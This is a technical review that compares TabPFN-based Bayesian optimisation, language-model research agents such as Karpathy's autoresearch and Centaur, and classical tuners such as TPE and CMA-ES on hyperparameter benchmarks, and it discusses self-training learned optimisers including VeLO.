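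How well TabPFN works in optimisation depends on the problem. On nine tasks with 30 settings, *Meta-Black-Box Optimization with Bi-Space Landscape Analysis and Dual-Control Mechanism for SAEA* (2025) found that TabPFN predicted the true scores more accurately than a Gaussian process did. But *Benchmarking Tabular Foundation Models as Surrogates in Expensive Evolutionary Optimization* (2026) identified specific failure modes and warned against treating TabPFN as a universal replacement for other surrogates.

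### The Amazon study

Rogers and Ponnada's paper for the AutoML 2026 conference, *Zero-Shot Bayesian Optimization with TabPFN*, uses the public TabPFN v2 weights without further training. For a problem like the image classifier's, their software starts with ten random trials. It then generates 5,000 evenly spread candidates, and TabPFN predicts a mean and standard deviation for each in a single pass. The software picks the candidate with the best upper confidence bound, using κ = 1. *GIT-BO* (2025) had already used TabPFN as a surrogate in a similar way, but for artificial problems with far more settings.

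The main test was HPO-B, with 86 tasks and five runs per task. The scores below are one minus the normalised regret after 50 trials, so a lead of 0.02 is 2% of the gap in performance between the worst and best known settings.

| Baseline | TabPFN's average lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 0.046 | 0.033 to 0.060 |
| TPE, from the Optuna package | 0.038 | 0.027 to 0.050 |
| Gaussian process, upper confidence bound | 0.033 | 0.022 to 0.044 |
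| PFNs4BO, HEBO-based prior | 0.020 | 0.009 to 0.032 |
| PFNs4BO, neural-network prior | 0.017 | 0.009 to 0.027 |
| DRE | 0.008 | −0.002 to 0.020 |
| Gaussian process, EI | 0.006 | −0.001 to 0.013 |

TabPFN beat five of the seven and had no clear lead over the other two, one of which is an ordinary Gaussian process with EI. The Gaussian process that lost used the benchmark's default of κ = 0.1, so it explored very little.

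The win over PFNs4BO is also less impressive than it looks. Two of the 16 search spaces account for about four-fifths of the average lead. In one of them, space 6766, a hyperparameter should be on a logarithmic scale but isn't. Müller and colleagues knew about this problem, and on HPO-B they used a correction that stretches badly scaled hyperparameters. Rogers and Ponnada ran PFNs4BO without that correction.

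DRE is a group of networks that learn to rank settings, and it needs separate training on earlier results from each search space. The claim that TabPFN needs half the budget is based on TabPFN after 50 trials matching DRE after 100, with an average difference of only 0.0002. But DRE gained only about 0.0085 from its second 50 trials, so TabPFN needed only a small lead at 50 trials to match DRE's final score. On roughly 80% of the tasks, repeated runs all ended with the same score. The claim also fails early in a search, since DRE after 20 trials was 0.017 ahead of TabPFN after ten.

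YAHPO-Gym, the other benchmark, has 14 tuning problems with up to 39 settings each, many of which apply only if another setting has a certain value. The scores are predictions from neural networks fitted to real results. TabPFN came third of four in average rank after 50 trials, behind HEBO and TPE and ahead of another package, SMAC, though no pairwise difference was statistically significant.

### Does calibration explain the result?

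Rogers and Ponnada attribute TabPFN's performance to calibration. Without any adjustment to its predictions, the true score fell within its 95% intervals 94% of the time on HPO-B and 95% of the time on YAHPO-Gym. In the worst search space, it did so 84% of the time.

They argue that any standard acquisition function is good enough when the model's uncertainties are reliable. On HPO-B, expected improvement and upper confidence bound gave average results within 0.01 of each other, even though their top ten candidates had only 1.5 in common on average. The choice of function mattered with TabDPT, another table model, whose intervals contained the true score just 35% of the time. After the researchers corrected TabDPT's uncertainties, the two functions gave equivalent results with it too.

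The TabDPT experiment is good evidence that calibration matters. The equivalence on HPO-B is weaker evidence, because two different rules will also perform equally well on a task easy enough for both to find the best setting.

### TabPFN against ZeroShotOpt

ZeroShotOpt is the only trajectory-trained model in the study. Rogers and Ponnada ran its released weights instead of relying on Meindl and colleagues' published figures. They cite OptFormer but did not run it or compare TabPFN with its published results. They also wrongly describe PFNs4BO as trained on trajectories, when it learned from random points on artificial functions.

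After 50 trials, TabPFN was ahead of ZeroShotOpt on 13 of the 16 HPO-B search spaces and on all 11 YAHPO-Gym problems that ZeroShotOpt could handle. The two took 0.081 and 0.082 seconds per trial on the same graphics processor.

This shows that a general table model can beat one trajectory-trained optimiser on tuning benchmarks, but not that trajectories are useless, because the two systems differ in almost everything else. ZeroShotOpt trained on 1.6 million smooth functions of continuous settings, whereas TabPFN trained on about 100 million tables that included categories, abrupt steps and missing values, all of which occur in tuning problems. ZeroShotOpt chooses among four proposals of its own, and TabPFN among 5,000 candidates. The comparison also used the original ZeroShotOpt, not the version fine-tuned on HPO-B.

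### What a search policy could add

A model of functions predicts what score a setting would get, while a model of trajectories can also learn a *search policy*, a rule for what to test next given the results and the trials remaining. *Direct Regret Optimization in Bayesian Optimization* (2025) makes the same distinction between PFNs4BO, which replaces the surrogate (the model that predicts scores), and its own network, which learns a search policy from simulated searches.

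Unlike EI, ZeroShotOpt receives the number of trials to come as an input, so it could learn to explore early and settle down later.

A policy also supplies candidates. In the OptFormer experiments, candidates from the imitated optimiser worked better than random ones, but there were only 100 of them. If one candidate in a thousand would improve on the best so far, 100 random candidates have a 10% chance of including one, and 5,000 have a 99% chance. A fast predictor can therefore make up for the lack of a policy by checking more candidates when there are few settings to tune, but with many settings, good combinations may be too rare for that.

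Part of a policy can also be learned without trajectories. Müller and colleagues trained a PFN to estimate how much a trial would raise the best predicted score, a rule that looks one step further ahead than EI. Choosing at random between this rule and EI did better than EI alone on the four HPO-B search spaces with three or fewer settings. *α-PFN* (2026) uses a similar network to speed up entropy search.

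*IQS-BO* (Geminiani and Klein, 2026) trains a network to choose the next trial directly. Because the training functions are artificial, the software can evaluate every candidate and label the best one. The network learns to predict that candidate from only a few noisy trials. Since the labels don't come from another optimiser's choices, the ceiling on imitation doesn't apply. The network beat PFNs4BO trained on the same functions, and it matched or beat TabPFN and ZeroShotOpt. However, it still considers only the next trial, and each network handles one fixed number of settings.

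### A fair test of trajectories

A fair test could train two networks of the same size on ZeroShotOpt's 1.6 million functions, one on random points and the other on the same number of points from recorded searches. Both would then be tested on the same benchmark, scoring the same candidates with the same acquisition function. If the second network did better, the recorded searches would have made it a better predictor, perhaps because they contain more points near good settings. The second network would then propose its own settings on that benchmark, and any further gain would come from its search policy.

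No published study appears to have done this. Geminiani and Klein come closest, since they used the same functions for IQS-BO and PFNs4BO, but neither network learned from trajectories. *Transfer Learning Architectures for Scalable Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (2026) shows why the acquisition step needs to be equal. Its transfer-learning models outperformed a Gaussian process, but originally used a different acquisition rule. With the same rule, the transfer-learning model still had about an eighth of the Gaussian process's regret on one set of materials, so its lead there came from the model itself. But its results depended strongly on the rule, unlike TabPFN's on HPO-B.

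TabPFN's training tables come from a fixed generator, so its own searches add no data for training a successor, however good they are. TabPFN could still help by tuning the generator or the successor's training settings, but Rogers and Ponnada did not try either.

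## Autoresearch: language-model agents against classical tuning methods

Every optimiser described so far chooses values for a fixed list of settings. Vizier can try a new learning rate for the image classifier, but it can't add a component to the engineer's program. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI and later head of AI at Tesla, presented *autoresearch*, in which a language-model agent edits the training program itself.

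### Edit, train, keep or discard

The program trains a small language model with about 50 million parameters. An online explainer, *karpathy/autoresearch*, quotes Karpathy's outline of the loop:

1. The agent edits the training code. The edit can be a new learning rate, a different weight-update rule or a change to the network's architecture.
2. The program trains the small model for five minutes.
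3. The software measures the model's loss on text that was not in the training data.
4. The agent keeps the edit if the loss fell and discards it otherwise, then goes back to step 1.

The loss is measured in bits per byte, which is the total −log₂ p loss for predicting a text divided by the text's length in bytes. Lower is better, and a model that gave every correct byte a probability of one half would score 1.

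*‘The Karpathy Loop’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped. Together, these changes cut the training time of a somewhat larger model by 11%. Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, tried the system on company data and reported a 19% gain after 37 experiments overnight. Both men announced their results on X, and neither compared the agent with another tuning method.

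Kahn also points out that the agent improves a different and much smaller model than the language model that writes its edits. The language model is no better after 700 experiments than before, so the gains are one-off.

### Is it more than hyperparameter tuning?

Some critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML, which Google, Microsoft and others had used for years to search automatically for good data, architectures and settings. Karpathy answered that neural architecture search, the branch of AutoML that designs networks, was "totally useless by comparison". His agent writes arbitrary code, learns from earlier experiments and can access the internet.

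Karpathy is right that the agent can make changes no tuner could, but those changes may not produce the gains. *Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a later paper presenting a benchmark built on his code, counts only two architectural changes beyond routine hyperparameter tuning in his reported results. If most of the gain comes from tuning, an ordinary tuner given the same settings should do about as well and cost much less.

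*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compares language-model agents with classical tuning methods. The strongest classical methods in the study were TPE, CMA-ES and SMAC, the last of which uses a random forest as its surrogate model.

### TPE and CMA-ES

The *tree-structured Parzen estimator* (TPE) is a form of Bayesian optimisation that models where good settings lie instead of predicting their scores. It splits the finished trials into a good group, for example the best tenth, and the rest. It estimates each group's density across the search space by placing a small bell curve on every trial and adding up the curves. It then draws candidates from the good group's density and tests the one with the highest ratio of good-group density to other-group density. If 30% of the good trials and 5% of the others had a learning rate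 near 0.04, the ratio there is about 6.

CMA-ES, short for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, draws new settings x from a normal distribution in many dimensions:

x ~ N(m, σ²C)

The mean m is the method's current best guess, the step size σ sets how far from m it samples, and the covariance matrix C describes which settings should change together. After each round of trials, the method moves m towards the settings that scored best and stretches C in their direction. If the best trials combined large batch sizes with high learning rates, later samples tend to raise or lower both together. The step size grows when successive moves of m point the same way and shrinks when they cancel out.

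### OPRO and LLAMBO: asking a language model for the next setting

Researchers had used language models as tuners before autoresearch. In OPRO, from 2024, the software summarises past trials in a prompt and the language model writes the next setting. This procedure is similar to OptFormer's, but OptFormer had learned from millions of tuning records, while a general language model has to rely on what it learned from ordinary text. Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues (2026) note in *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* that methods like OPRO have no explicit surrogate, so they search without a measure of uncertainty to guide them.

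LLAMBO, also from 2024, keeps the Bayesian optimisation loop but replaces the Gaussian process with a language model, which predicts the scores of new candidates from past trials. An acquisition function then chooses among the candidates. The language model's advantage over a Gaussian process is that it can use the names of the settings. For example, its training text includes many statements that a very high learning rate is usually bad, which a Gaussian process would have to infer from trials.

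### Nine methods, 24 hours each

Ferreira and colleagues automatically collected every constant in Karpathy's code whose name was in capital letters. This gave 14 hyperparameters: the depth and proportions of the network, two batch sizes, four learning rates, the weight decay, three numbers that shape the learning-rate schedule, and the pattern of short-range and long-range attention. They set the permitted ranges by hand, which gave the classical methods some human knowledge.

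Each method had 24 hours of training time on one H200 graphics processor, with five minutes per trial, and the team repeated each search with three random seeds. All searches started from Karpathy's own settings, which score about 0.991. If a configuration exceeded the 80 GB memory limit, the run crashed within 30 seconds and received a score of 100. This penalty would badly distort a plain Gaussian process, but TPE and CMA-ES use only the ranking of the trials.

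The study tested TPE, CMA-ES, SMAC and random search, along with two versions of LLAMBO, two agents modelled on Karpathy's, and a hybrid named Centaur. One of the two agents rewrote the training code freely, while the other could only choose values for the 14 hyperparameters. Most of the language-model runs used Qwen3.5, an open model with 27 billion parameters. The table gives the mean best score across the three seeds and the share of trials that ran out of memory.

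| Method | Bits per byte | Standard deviation | Out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 | 0.0012 | 17% |
| Centaur, Qwen 27B | 0.9763 | 0.0005 | 15% |
| TPE | 0.9768 | 0.0019 | 11% |
| Code-editing agent, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 | 0.0027 | 5% |
| SMAC | 0.9778 | 0.0020 | 36% |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 | 0.0036 | 16% |
| Code-editing agent, Qwen 27B | 0.9814 | 0.0046 | 12% |
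| LLAMBO, as in the original paper | 0.9862 | 0.0041 | 48% |
| Random search | 0.9873 | 0.0021 | 56% |
| LLAMBO, Optuna version | 0.9882 | 0.0012 | 61% |
| Settings-only agent, Qwen 27B | 0.9904 | 0.0002 | 1% |

TPE improved on Karpathy's settings by about 0.014, or 1.4%, and the code-editing agent with Opus 4.6 did almost exactly the same. Being able to rewrite the whole program gave the agent no advantage on this task over TPE, a 2011 method that adjusted 14 numbers and labels. That freedom also hurt weaker models such as Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, whose code failed in 87% to 94% of its trials.

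### Does running out of memory explain the poor results?

Ferreira and colleagues concluded that small and mid-sized language models struggle to keep track of a search. The two versions of LLAMBO ran out of memory in 48% and 61% of their trials, close to random search's 56%, even though, according to the team, both were given the full search history. TPE and CMA-ES have no built-in knowledge about memory, but they learned from earlier crashes and ran out in only 11% and 16% of trials.

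The evidence from the Optuna version is doubtful because failed trials were hidden from the tuner, so it couldn't learn to avoid crashes. The study's appendix lists this as one of the version's differences from the original. The version that follows the original paper included failed trials in its prompt, so its 48% is better evidence.

The time lost to crashes also explains little of the result. A crash takes under 30 seconds, so the roughly 380 crashes in an average search by the Optuna version used at most about three of its 24 hours. It still completed around 245 full training runs, compared with around 280 for TPE. The high crash rate is more likely a symptom of a search that learns little from its own results.

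Avoiding crashes does not guarantee a good search either. SMAC crashed in 36% of its trials and still came close to TPE's result. The settings-only agent almost never crashed but came last, because it changed the settings so little. Its average step from one trial to the next was about a seventh of TPE's, and after about 290 trials it had improved on Karpathy's settings by less than 0.001.

### How Centaur works

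Centaur combines CMA-ES with a language model. Each trial goes like this:

1. CMA-ES draws a proposal from its normal distribution.
2. In 30% of trials, chosen at random, the software sends the proposal to the language model, together with the mean, the step size, the covariance matrix, the five best configurations so far and the last 20 trials. The language model can accept the proposal or replace it.
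3. The program trains for five minutes with the chosen settings.
4. CMA-ES updates its mean, step size and covariance matrix with the result, whoever proposed the settings.

The team chose CMA-ES because its internal state is easy to put into a prompt. The mean is an actual configuration, and the covariance matrix is a table with labelled rows and columns. TPE's densities would be much harder to describe.

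In one trial, CMA-ES proposed long-range attention in every layer, a per-step batch size of 61 on the processor and a total batch size of 133,143. The language model switched to short-range attention, which needs less memory, and changed the batch sizes to 64 and 131,072, powers of two that suit the hardware. It also raised one learning rate from 0.208 to 0.3. The revised settings achieved a new best score for that search. CMA-ES uses no knowledge of attention or processors, so it could only have found these values by trial and error.

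The 27-billion-parameter Qwen model replaced every proposal it received, yet its own proposals weren't especially successful. In the one search for which the team gave a breakdown, the language model chose 88 of 275 trials and produced 6 of the 24 improvements. About 7% of its trials were improvements, compared with about 10% of CMA-ES's own. If the language model helped, much of the help must have come indirectly, through the information its trials gave CMA-ES. The team suggests that the language model kept unlucky searches from drifting into bad regions, since the standard deviation between seeds fell from 0.0036 for CMA-ES alone to 0.0005 with Qwen 27B.

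A Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters did as well in Centaur as the one with 27 billion, at 0.9766. This makes it less certain that knowledge of neural networks is what helps. The study could have tested this by replacing 30% of CMA-ES's proposals with something simpler, such as random changes to the best configuration so far, but it did not. Giving the language model more control worsened the results. When it chose 80% of the trials, the score was 0.9849 with the small model and 0.9902 with the larger one, both far worse than CMA-ES alone.

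### How much the differences mean

Three seeds are too few to rank the leading methods. TPE led the code-editing agent with Opus 4.6 by 0.0002, around a tenth of either method's standard deviation. CMA-ES had the best single search of the classical methods, at 0.9741, but also a poor one, at 0.9829, so a single run could have made it look strong or weak. Centaur with Opus 4.6 led TPE by 0.0029, a little over twice the standard error of the difference, which suggests a real difference but doesn't establish one with so few runs.

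Several choices in the design also affect the comparison:

- The 24 hours cover training only. The time that a language model takes to write a suggestion doesn't count, which favours the language-model methods.
- The team switched off Qwen's thinking mode, in which the model reasons at length before it answers. This probably worked against the Qwen-based methods.
- None of the language models could search the web or use other tools, although Karpathy had named internet access as one of his system's strengths.
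- The main runs used one small language model and one dataset. The strongest models tested, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were those of early 2026.

In May 2026, Ferreira and colleagues added more seeds and two newer Claude models, and warned against drawing strong conclusions from the first three seeds. TPE's mean was 0.9755 over eight seeds, and the code-editing agent with Opus 4.6 reached 0.9753 over five, so the two were still tied.

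The settings-only agent's score changed far more. It scored 0.9757 with Opus 4.6 and 0.9752 with the newer Opus 4.7, compared with 0.9904 with Qwen. The Claude models also ran without thinking mode. The first version of the study had concluded from Qwen's results that a fixed list of settings makes poor use of a language model's strengths, but a stronger model with the same 14 settings did as well as TPE.

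Centaur with Opus 4.6 still had the best score, 0.9738, with a one-sided p-value of 0.055 against TPE. But the team had compared TPE with nine combinations of method and Claude model. If the comparisons were independent, chance alone would produce at least one p-value that low about 40% of the time. With Opus 4.7, Centaur scored 0.9764, slightly worse than TPE, so its advantage may be specific to Opus 4.6 or due to chance.

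Researchers who repeat the experiment later will also have to deal with contamination. Ferreira and colleagues removed their detailed logs from the public repository because future language models might train on them and then score well from memory.

### When the agent can change more than the settings

Newer models clearly outperform TPE on tasks that reward changes to the program. In *Auto-Research Arena*, Chen and colleagues kept Karpathy's setting but replaced his single goal with nine, such as the fewest parameters, the least memory or the shortest training time. A candidate counted only if its loss was below 1.05 bits per byte and it stayed within limits on other resources. Each search had 100 experiments of up to ten minutes each. They compared six agent systems running on Claude Opus 5 with TPE, which could change only a preset list of hyperparameters.

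TPE came last on all nine goals. On one of them, it cut the model from 50.3 million parameters to 26.4 million, while the agents cut it to between 13.2 and 17.8 million. One of the agents' ideas was to store a single block of the network and apply it eight times instead of storing eight different blocks. TPE could make the network narrower or shallower, but none of the hyperparameters it tuned could make the network reuse a block. On goals like this, the benchmark mostly measures what each method is allowed to change rather than how well it searches.

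TPE cut the time needed to reach the required loss from 600 seconds to 510, and the agents cut it to between 210 and 270. This gap is harder to attribute solely to the agents' freedom to change the architecture, because learning rates and batch sizes matter a great deal for training time. The agents could still change the architecture here, so the gap reflects both better search and that extra freedom.

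Using a newer language model didn't guarantee beating the classical methods either. When Heuresis, one of the six agent systems, ran on GPT-6 Astra, it reduced the model being tuned to 33.0 million parameters, a worse result than TPE's. More elaborate agent systems had no consistent advantage. A simple loop that tries one change at a time and keeps the improvements, much like Karpathy's, came second overall with both language models.

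*Automating ML for Science* (2026) tested the value of code changes more directly. It gave Claude Opus 4.6 eight H200 processors for 12 hours on scientific machine-learning problems. When the agent could only run random search or TPE over the existing hyperparameters, it recovered a small fraction of the unrestricted agent's gain. But ten of the 20 starting points were already tuned, which left less for a tuner to find. Even if Karpathy's critics are right about his small language model, they could be wrong about these problems.

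Agents mostly make variations on known methods. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* had 18 models compete, without internet access, to train a 124-million-parameter language model to a fixed loss in as few steps as possible. The best, Claude Fable 5, cut the number of steps from 3,290 to 2,726, closing 82% of the gap to the human record of 2,600. None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. Most models found similar ideas, but the better ones ran better experiments, repeating borderline tests with several seeds and retrying ideas that had failed under an earlier version of the program. The test did not include a classical tuner for comparison.

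Gains from very short training runs may not last in longer ones. Chen and colleagues retrained several of their agents' programs for an hour instead of ten minutes. One program reached a loss of 0.9593 after 30 minutes with 43% less data than the original program needed. By the end of the hour, its loss was higher than the original's (0.9478 against 0.9295), partly because its learning rate had dropped almost to zero after 27 minutes. Optimising for the result after ten minutes does not reward keeping the model able to learn after that.

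### Knowledge of the problem and skill at searching

A language model can do well at tuning because it can draw on prior knowledge of parameters such as the learning rate, or because it searches well. Brunzema and colleagues separated these two explanations by giving Claude Opus 4.8 standard test functions with renamed parameters and shifted optima, which hid what the problem was. Without these changes, LLAMBO and the team's own agent could solve one of the functions at the first attempt, because its optimum is in the middle of the search space.

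On the disguised functions, LLAMBO and Centaur did much worse than Bayesian optimisation and sometimes worse than random search. Opus 4.8 is newer than any model in the Ferreira study, so a better language model did not fix the problem.

The results were different on a neural-network tuning benchmark where the prompt described the task. LLAMBO's prior knowledge helped it find good settings early, which is most useful when there are few trials. After the full search, it was about level with the Bayesian optimisation package Ax.

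The team's agent, Sara, can use a Gaussian process at any time. It can request predictions or proposals, narrow the search space, or ignore the output and test something else. In Centaur, by contrast, the language model only receives a summary of CMA-ES's state on some trials. Sara matched Ax on most of the disguised functions and kept the early advantage when it had a description.

*AgentHPOBench* (Huai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested very short searches on 30 public research projects, allowing only five trials after the starting configuration. A score of 0 means no improvement over the starting configuration, and 1 means matching the published result. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.407 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.305, while random search scored −0.034 and TPE scored −0.113.

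These scores exaggerate the gap, because the benchmark counts the last trial instead of the best one. Classical tuners aren't designed to make their last trial a safe one, since users normally keep the best result. TPE also has little data after five trials, and in the Optuna package it picks its first ten trials at random by default.

### SemanticOpt: training a language model to search

If a language model has useful knowledge but searches poorly, training it on good searches might teach it to search better. Meindl, Tian and colleagues (2025), the team behind ZeroShotOpt, tested this in the current version of *SemanticOpt* by fine-tuning the 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model on more than 100,000 search records. The training took about two and a half days on four H200 processors.

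All the training records come from synthetic tuning problems. The team drew some objective functions from Gaussian processes and added abrupt jumps, constraints and regions where experiments fail. For the others, they asked another Qwen model to invent realistic problems, such as choosing the lighting for an indoor farm, and to make up 100 settings with their scores. They then fitted a model to the invented scores so that an optimiser could query any setting.

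HEBO, the Bayesian optimisation package compared earlier with Vizier and TabPFN, produced the searches. The team ran it with three different surrogates on each function and kept the search from whichever surrogate had done best after 10, 25, 50 or 100 trials. Each record contains the settings HEBO chose and the mean and standard deviation its surrogate predicted for them. SemanticOpt learns to write all three, so it imitates both the search and the surrogate.

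To tune something new, the user describes the problem in words and asks for five starting configurations. For each later trial, the software samples two proposals and picks the one with the higher expected improvement, which it calculates from the model's predictions. OptFormer selected its trials in much the same way, but it started without Qwen's knowledge of what a learning rate is and had to learn this from tuning records.

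Meindl and colleagues report that SemanticOpt did better on average than Bayesian optimisation and other language-model methods when it had a useful description of the problem. They tested it on tasks ranging from neural-network tuning to paint mixing and a cookie recipe, and for most tasks they used models fitted to earlier results instead of running new experiments.

The invented problems could limit what SemanticOpt learns. A made-up score for a lighting schedule reflects a Qwen model's assumptions about plants, and fine-tuning on it can reinforce wrong assumptions as easily as correct ones. The quality of the searches it imitates also limits SemanticOpt, as it does other optimisers trained by imitation, although keeping the best of three surrogates gave it better examples than any single surrogate would have.

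## Optimisers that train themselves: the 2021 experiment by Metz and colleagues, and VeLO

Learned optimisers can also replace SGD or Adam in the inner loop. Such an optimiser is itself a neural network, so it needs an inner-loop optimiser for its own training. That could be another learned optimiser, or even the optimiser being trained.

### Replacing the update rule with a network

Plain SGD changes each weight w by the rule

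w_new = w_old − α·g

where g is the gradient for that weight and α is the learning rate. With a weight of 0.500, a gradient of 2 and a learning rate of 0.01, the new weight is 0.480. A learned inner-loop optimiser replaces the product α·g with the output of a small network U, which has weights θ of its own:

w_new = w_old − U(gradient and other features; θ)

The features usually include the weight's current value and, as in Adam, running averages of its past gradients and their squares. The same small network handles every weight of the model, so it can in principle train models of any size.

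*Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute* (Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues, 2020) describes a version in which the network outputs two numbers, a and b, and the weight changes by exp(a)·b. The exponential lets the network produce both very large and very small steps. If a is −5 and b is 0.8, the weight changes by about 0.005.

### Meta-training

Finding good values for θ is called *meta-training*. One round works like this:

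1. Draw a task, such as a small image classifier with its dataset.
2. Train that model from scratch with the learned optimiser, for perhaps 10,000 steps.
3. Record the loss the model reached. This is the *meta-loss*.
4. Adjust θ so that the meta-loss falls, and start again with new tasks.

Step 4 needs the gradient of the meta-loss with respect to θ. Computing it by tracing derivatives back through thousands of training steps is costly and unstable, because a tiny change in θ can send the whole run elsewhere. Metz and colleagues used *evolution strategies* instead. The software draws a random direction ε, trains the model twice with slightly different optimisers, and compares the results:

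estimated gradient = ε·(L(θ + σε) − L(θ − σε))/(2σ)

Here L is the meta-loss and σ is the size of the change, 0.01 in the 2020 work. Suppose ε is 1 for some weight in θ, and the two runs reach losses of 0.70 and 0.74. The estimate is then −0.04/0.02 = −2, so raising that weight should lower the loss. A single estimate is very noisy because ε changes all the weights in θ at once, so the software averages many estimates.

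An optimiser then turns the averaged estimate into a change to θ. This was usually Adam, but a learned optimiser could replace it.

### A trained optimiser trains new ones

Training the 2020 optimiser on about 6,000 tasks took roughly 5,000 CPU-years. On new tasks of the same kind, it reached an average normalised loss of 0.113 without tuning, compared with 0.152 for Adam with a learning rate chosen from 14 trials per task. A variant of Adam did better than both, at 0.086, when the team tried ten settings from a ready-made list on each task.

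The team then used this finished optimiser in place of Adam to meta-train new ones from random weights. For 10,000 updates, the new optimisers improved about as fast as they did with a well-chosen Adam, even though none of the 6,000 tasks the original had trained on resembled training an optimiser. After that, performance got worse and training diverged. The original optimiser had learned on runs of 10,000 steps, so the team suspected that it needed training on longer ones.

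Adam had also trained the original optimiser. In the new round, the learned optimiser made no progress without a safeguard from the Adam setup that limited every gradient value to between −0.1 and 0.1. The researchers compare the result to a compiler that can compile its own source code. The comparison fits the evidence well, because such a compiler is complete but not necessarily better than before, and the new optimisers were at best about as good as those Adam would have produced.

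### The 2021 experiment: starting from random optimisers

In 2021, Metz and colleagues started with a population of learned optimisers with random weights and used them to train themselves. They did not use Adam or any other hand-designed optimiser to update any weights, nor did they use any earlier optimiser that had been trained with Adam.

A random optimiser makes almost arbitrary changes, so it is bad at training itself. Metz and colleagues handled this with a form of *population-based training*, a method that trains several candidates in parallel and periodically replaces the weaker ones with copies of the stronger. Some random optimisers will by chance lower the loss slightly more than others, and selection can keep these even before any optimiser makes good updates.

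Progress was slow at first, but as the optimisers improved, they became better at updating their own weights, and progress quickly sped up. The researchers describe this as a positive feedback loop. The loop is closed in the sense used earlier, because the optimisers' output improves the optimisers themselves.

Acceleration of this kind is easier from a random start than from a good one. A random optimiser is far worse than Adam, so its improvement can accelerate for a long time and only bring it level with Adam. The loss on a fixed set of tasks also has a lower limit, and progress must slow as the optimisers approach it. For the loop to carry on, it would have to keep producing better optimisers after passing the best hand-designed one, with the same tasks and computing budget.

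People also designed the network's architecture, chose the training tasks, defined what counts as a good result, and wrote the rule for selecting and copying members of the population. That rule is itself a simple search method, though not an optimiser like Adam. The optimisers could improve their weights, but not their inputs, structure or tasks.

In *VeLO*, Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) judged that the optimisers from the 2020 and 2021 attempts were not reliable enough to do all the meta-training. They tried a much larger scale in their own project.

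### VeLO: architecture and meta-training

VeLO, short for versatile learned optimiser, has to use little compute because part of it runs once for every weight of the model at every training step. It therefore splits the work between two networks. A recurrent network with 512 units runs once per *tensor*, which is a block of weights such as one layer's matrix. It takes in averages over the block, the training loss and the fraction of the run completed. It outputs the weights of a second, tiny network with two layers of four units, which computes the change to each weight in the block.

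A model with 100 million weights might store them in 200 tensors. The larger network then runs 200 times per step and the tiny one 100 million times, so most of VeLO's capacity adds little computation. The copies of the recurrent network also share a summary signal, which lets VeLO coordinate updates across layers.

A program generated the tasks by combining model types, datasets, sizes and other choices at random. The models included image classifiers, transformers, recurrent networks and other learned optimisers. To get more variety, the team altered some tasks, for example by lowering the numerical precision. Meta-training began with small models and short runs and moved on to larger ones. It took about four weeks on up to 4,000 accelerators and used about 4,000 TPU-months in total (a TPU is Google's AI chip).

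VeLO's meta-loss was the loss at the end of each run, whereas most earlier work had used the average over the run. VeLO therefore learned to allow a higher loss midway if that led to a lower one at the end. It often lowers the loss sharply just before the run finishes, so the user has to specify the number of steps in advance. VeLO also learned a schedule that nobody had programmed, in which step sizes grow quickly at the start and shrink later.

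### Gains over tuned baselines

The team tested VeLO on 83 small tasks, each taking under an hour to train on one accelerator. They measured how many steps Adam, with its learning rate tuned for each task, needed to match the loss VeLO reached in 10,000 steps. VeLO was faster on every task, more than four times as fast on about half of them, and more than 16 times as fast on 14%. A single VeLO run also beat the best of 1,000 trials with NAdamW, an extended version of Adam, on more than 85% of the tasks.

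These tasks resembled VeLO's training tasks. Metz and colleagues also report results for a wider set of 109 tasks, which includes harder cases such as training other learned optimisers. VeLO's median speed-up there was 2.2, still higher than the 1.75 for NAdamW tuned over 1,000 trials. But at the 5th percentile VeLO scored 0.02, so the baseline needed only a fiftieth as many steps as VeLO, while NAdamW scored 1.07.

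VeLO also did well on some larger problems unlike its training tasks. It matched or beat the best of 20 Adam trials on five of six workloads from MLCommons, an industry benchmark group. When used to train a network that predicts the energies of crystals, it did better in 46,000 steps than the existing setup did in 184,000.

### Failures on long runs and large models

Metz and colleagues count any result below a tuned baseline as a failure, and they list several kinds:

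- **Long runs.** VeLO's advantage shrank as runs approached 200,000 steps, the longest in its meta-training. On the crystal task, runs of 200,000 steps or more ended with a worse result than shorter ones.
- **Large models.** Performance fell behind above roughly 500 million parameters. VeLO was unstable on a language model with 8 billion parameters, and it did worse than an untuned standard optimiser even though it used four times as much data per step.
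- **Continued training.** VeLO had always started from random weights in meta-training. When the team used it to continue a run that another optimiser had begun, the loss jumped immediately.
- **Reinforcement learning.** On a task in which a simulated four-legged robot has to walk, VeLO did worse than Adam. In one version of the task the robot only learned to stand still.

A language model with 100 million parameters also diverged on many runs, because its internal values grew without limit. The team fixed this with a little *weight decay*, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. But somebody has to choose the strength of the decay, and VeLO was meant to work without any settings chosen by hand.

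VeLO's failures on large models matter most for AI development, because faster training of those models would save the most computing time. VeLO began to fall behind at 500 million parameters, and only a few of the models in its training tasks were even 5% of that size. Including many more of these larger models would have made meta-training take far more computing time, because every estimate of the meta-gradient requires complete training runs.

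### VeLO as the trainer of its own successor

The VeLO team also tested how well the finished optimiser could meta-train other learned optimisers. On small problems, where the new optimiser had to learn only one task, VeLO often matched or beat Adam, though it diverged on one of them. On a mixture of four small image tasks, it matched Adam when training a simple learned optimiser but diverged when training one with VeLO's own architecture. Using four times as many tasks per update reduced the noise in the gradients and made training more stable, but VeLO still lagged behind a well-tuned Adam.

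The full-scale test used VeLO as the optimiser in the same setup that had produced it, with about 4,000 machines. The meta-loss fell at first but diverged after about 500 updates. VeLO had been trained on runs of up to 200,000 steps, so the length of the run can't explain the divergence.

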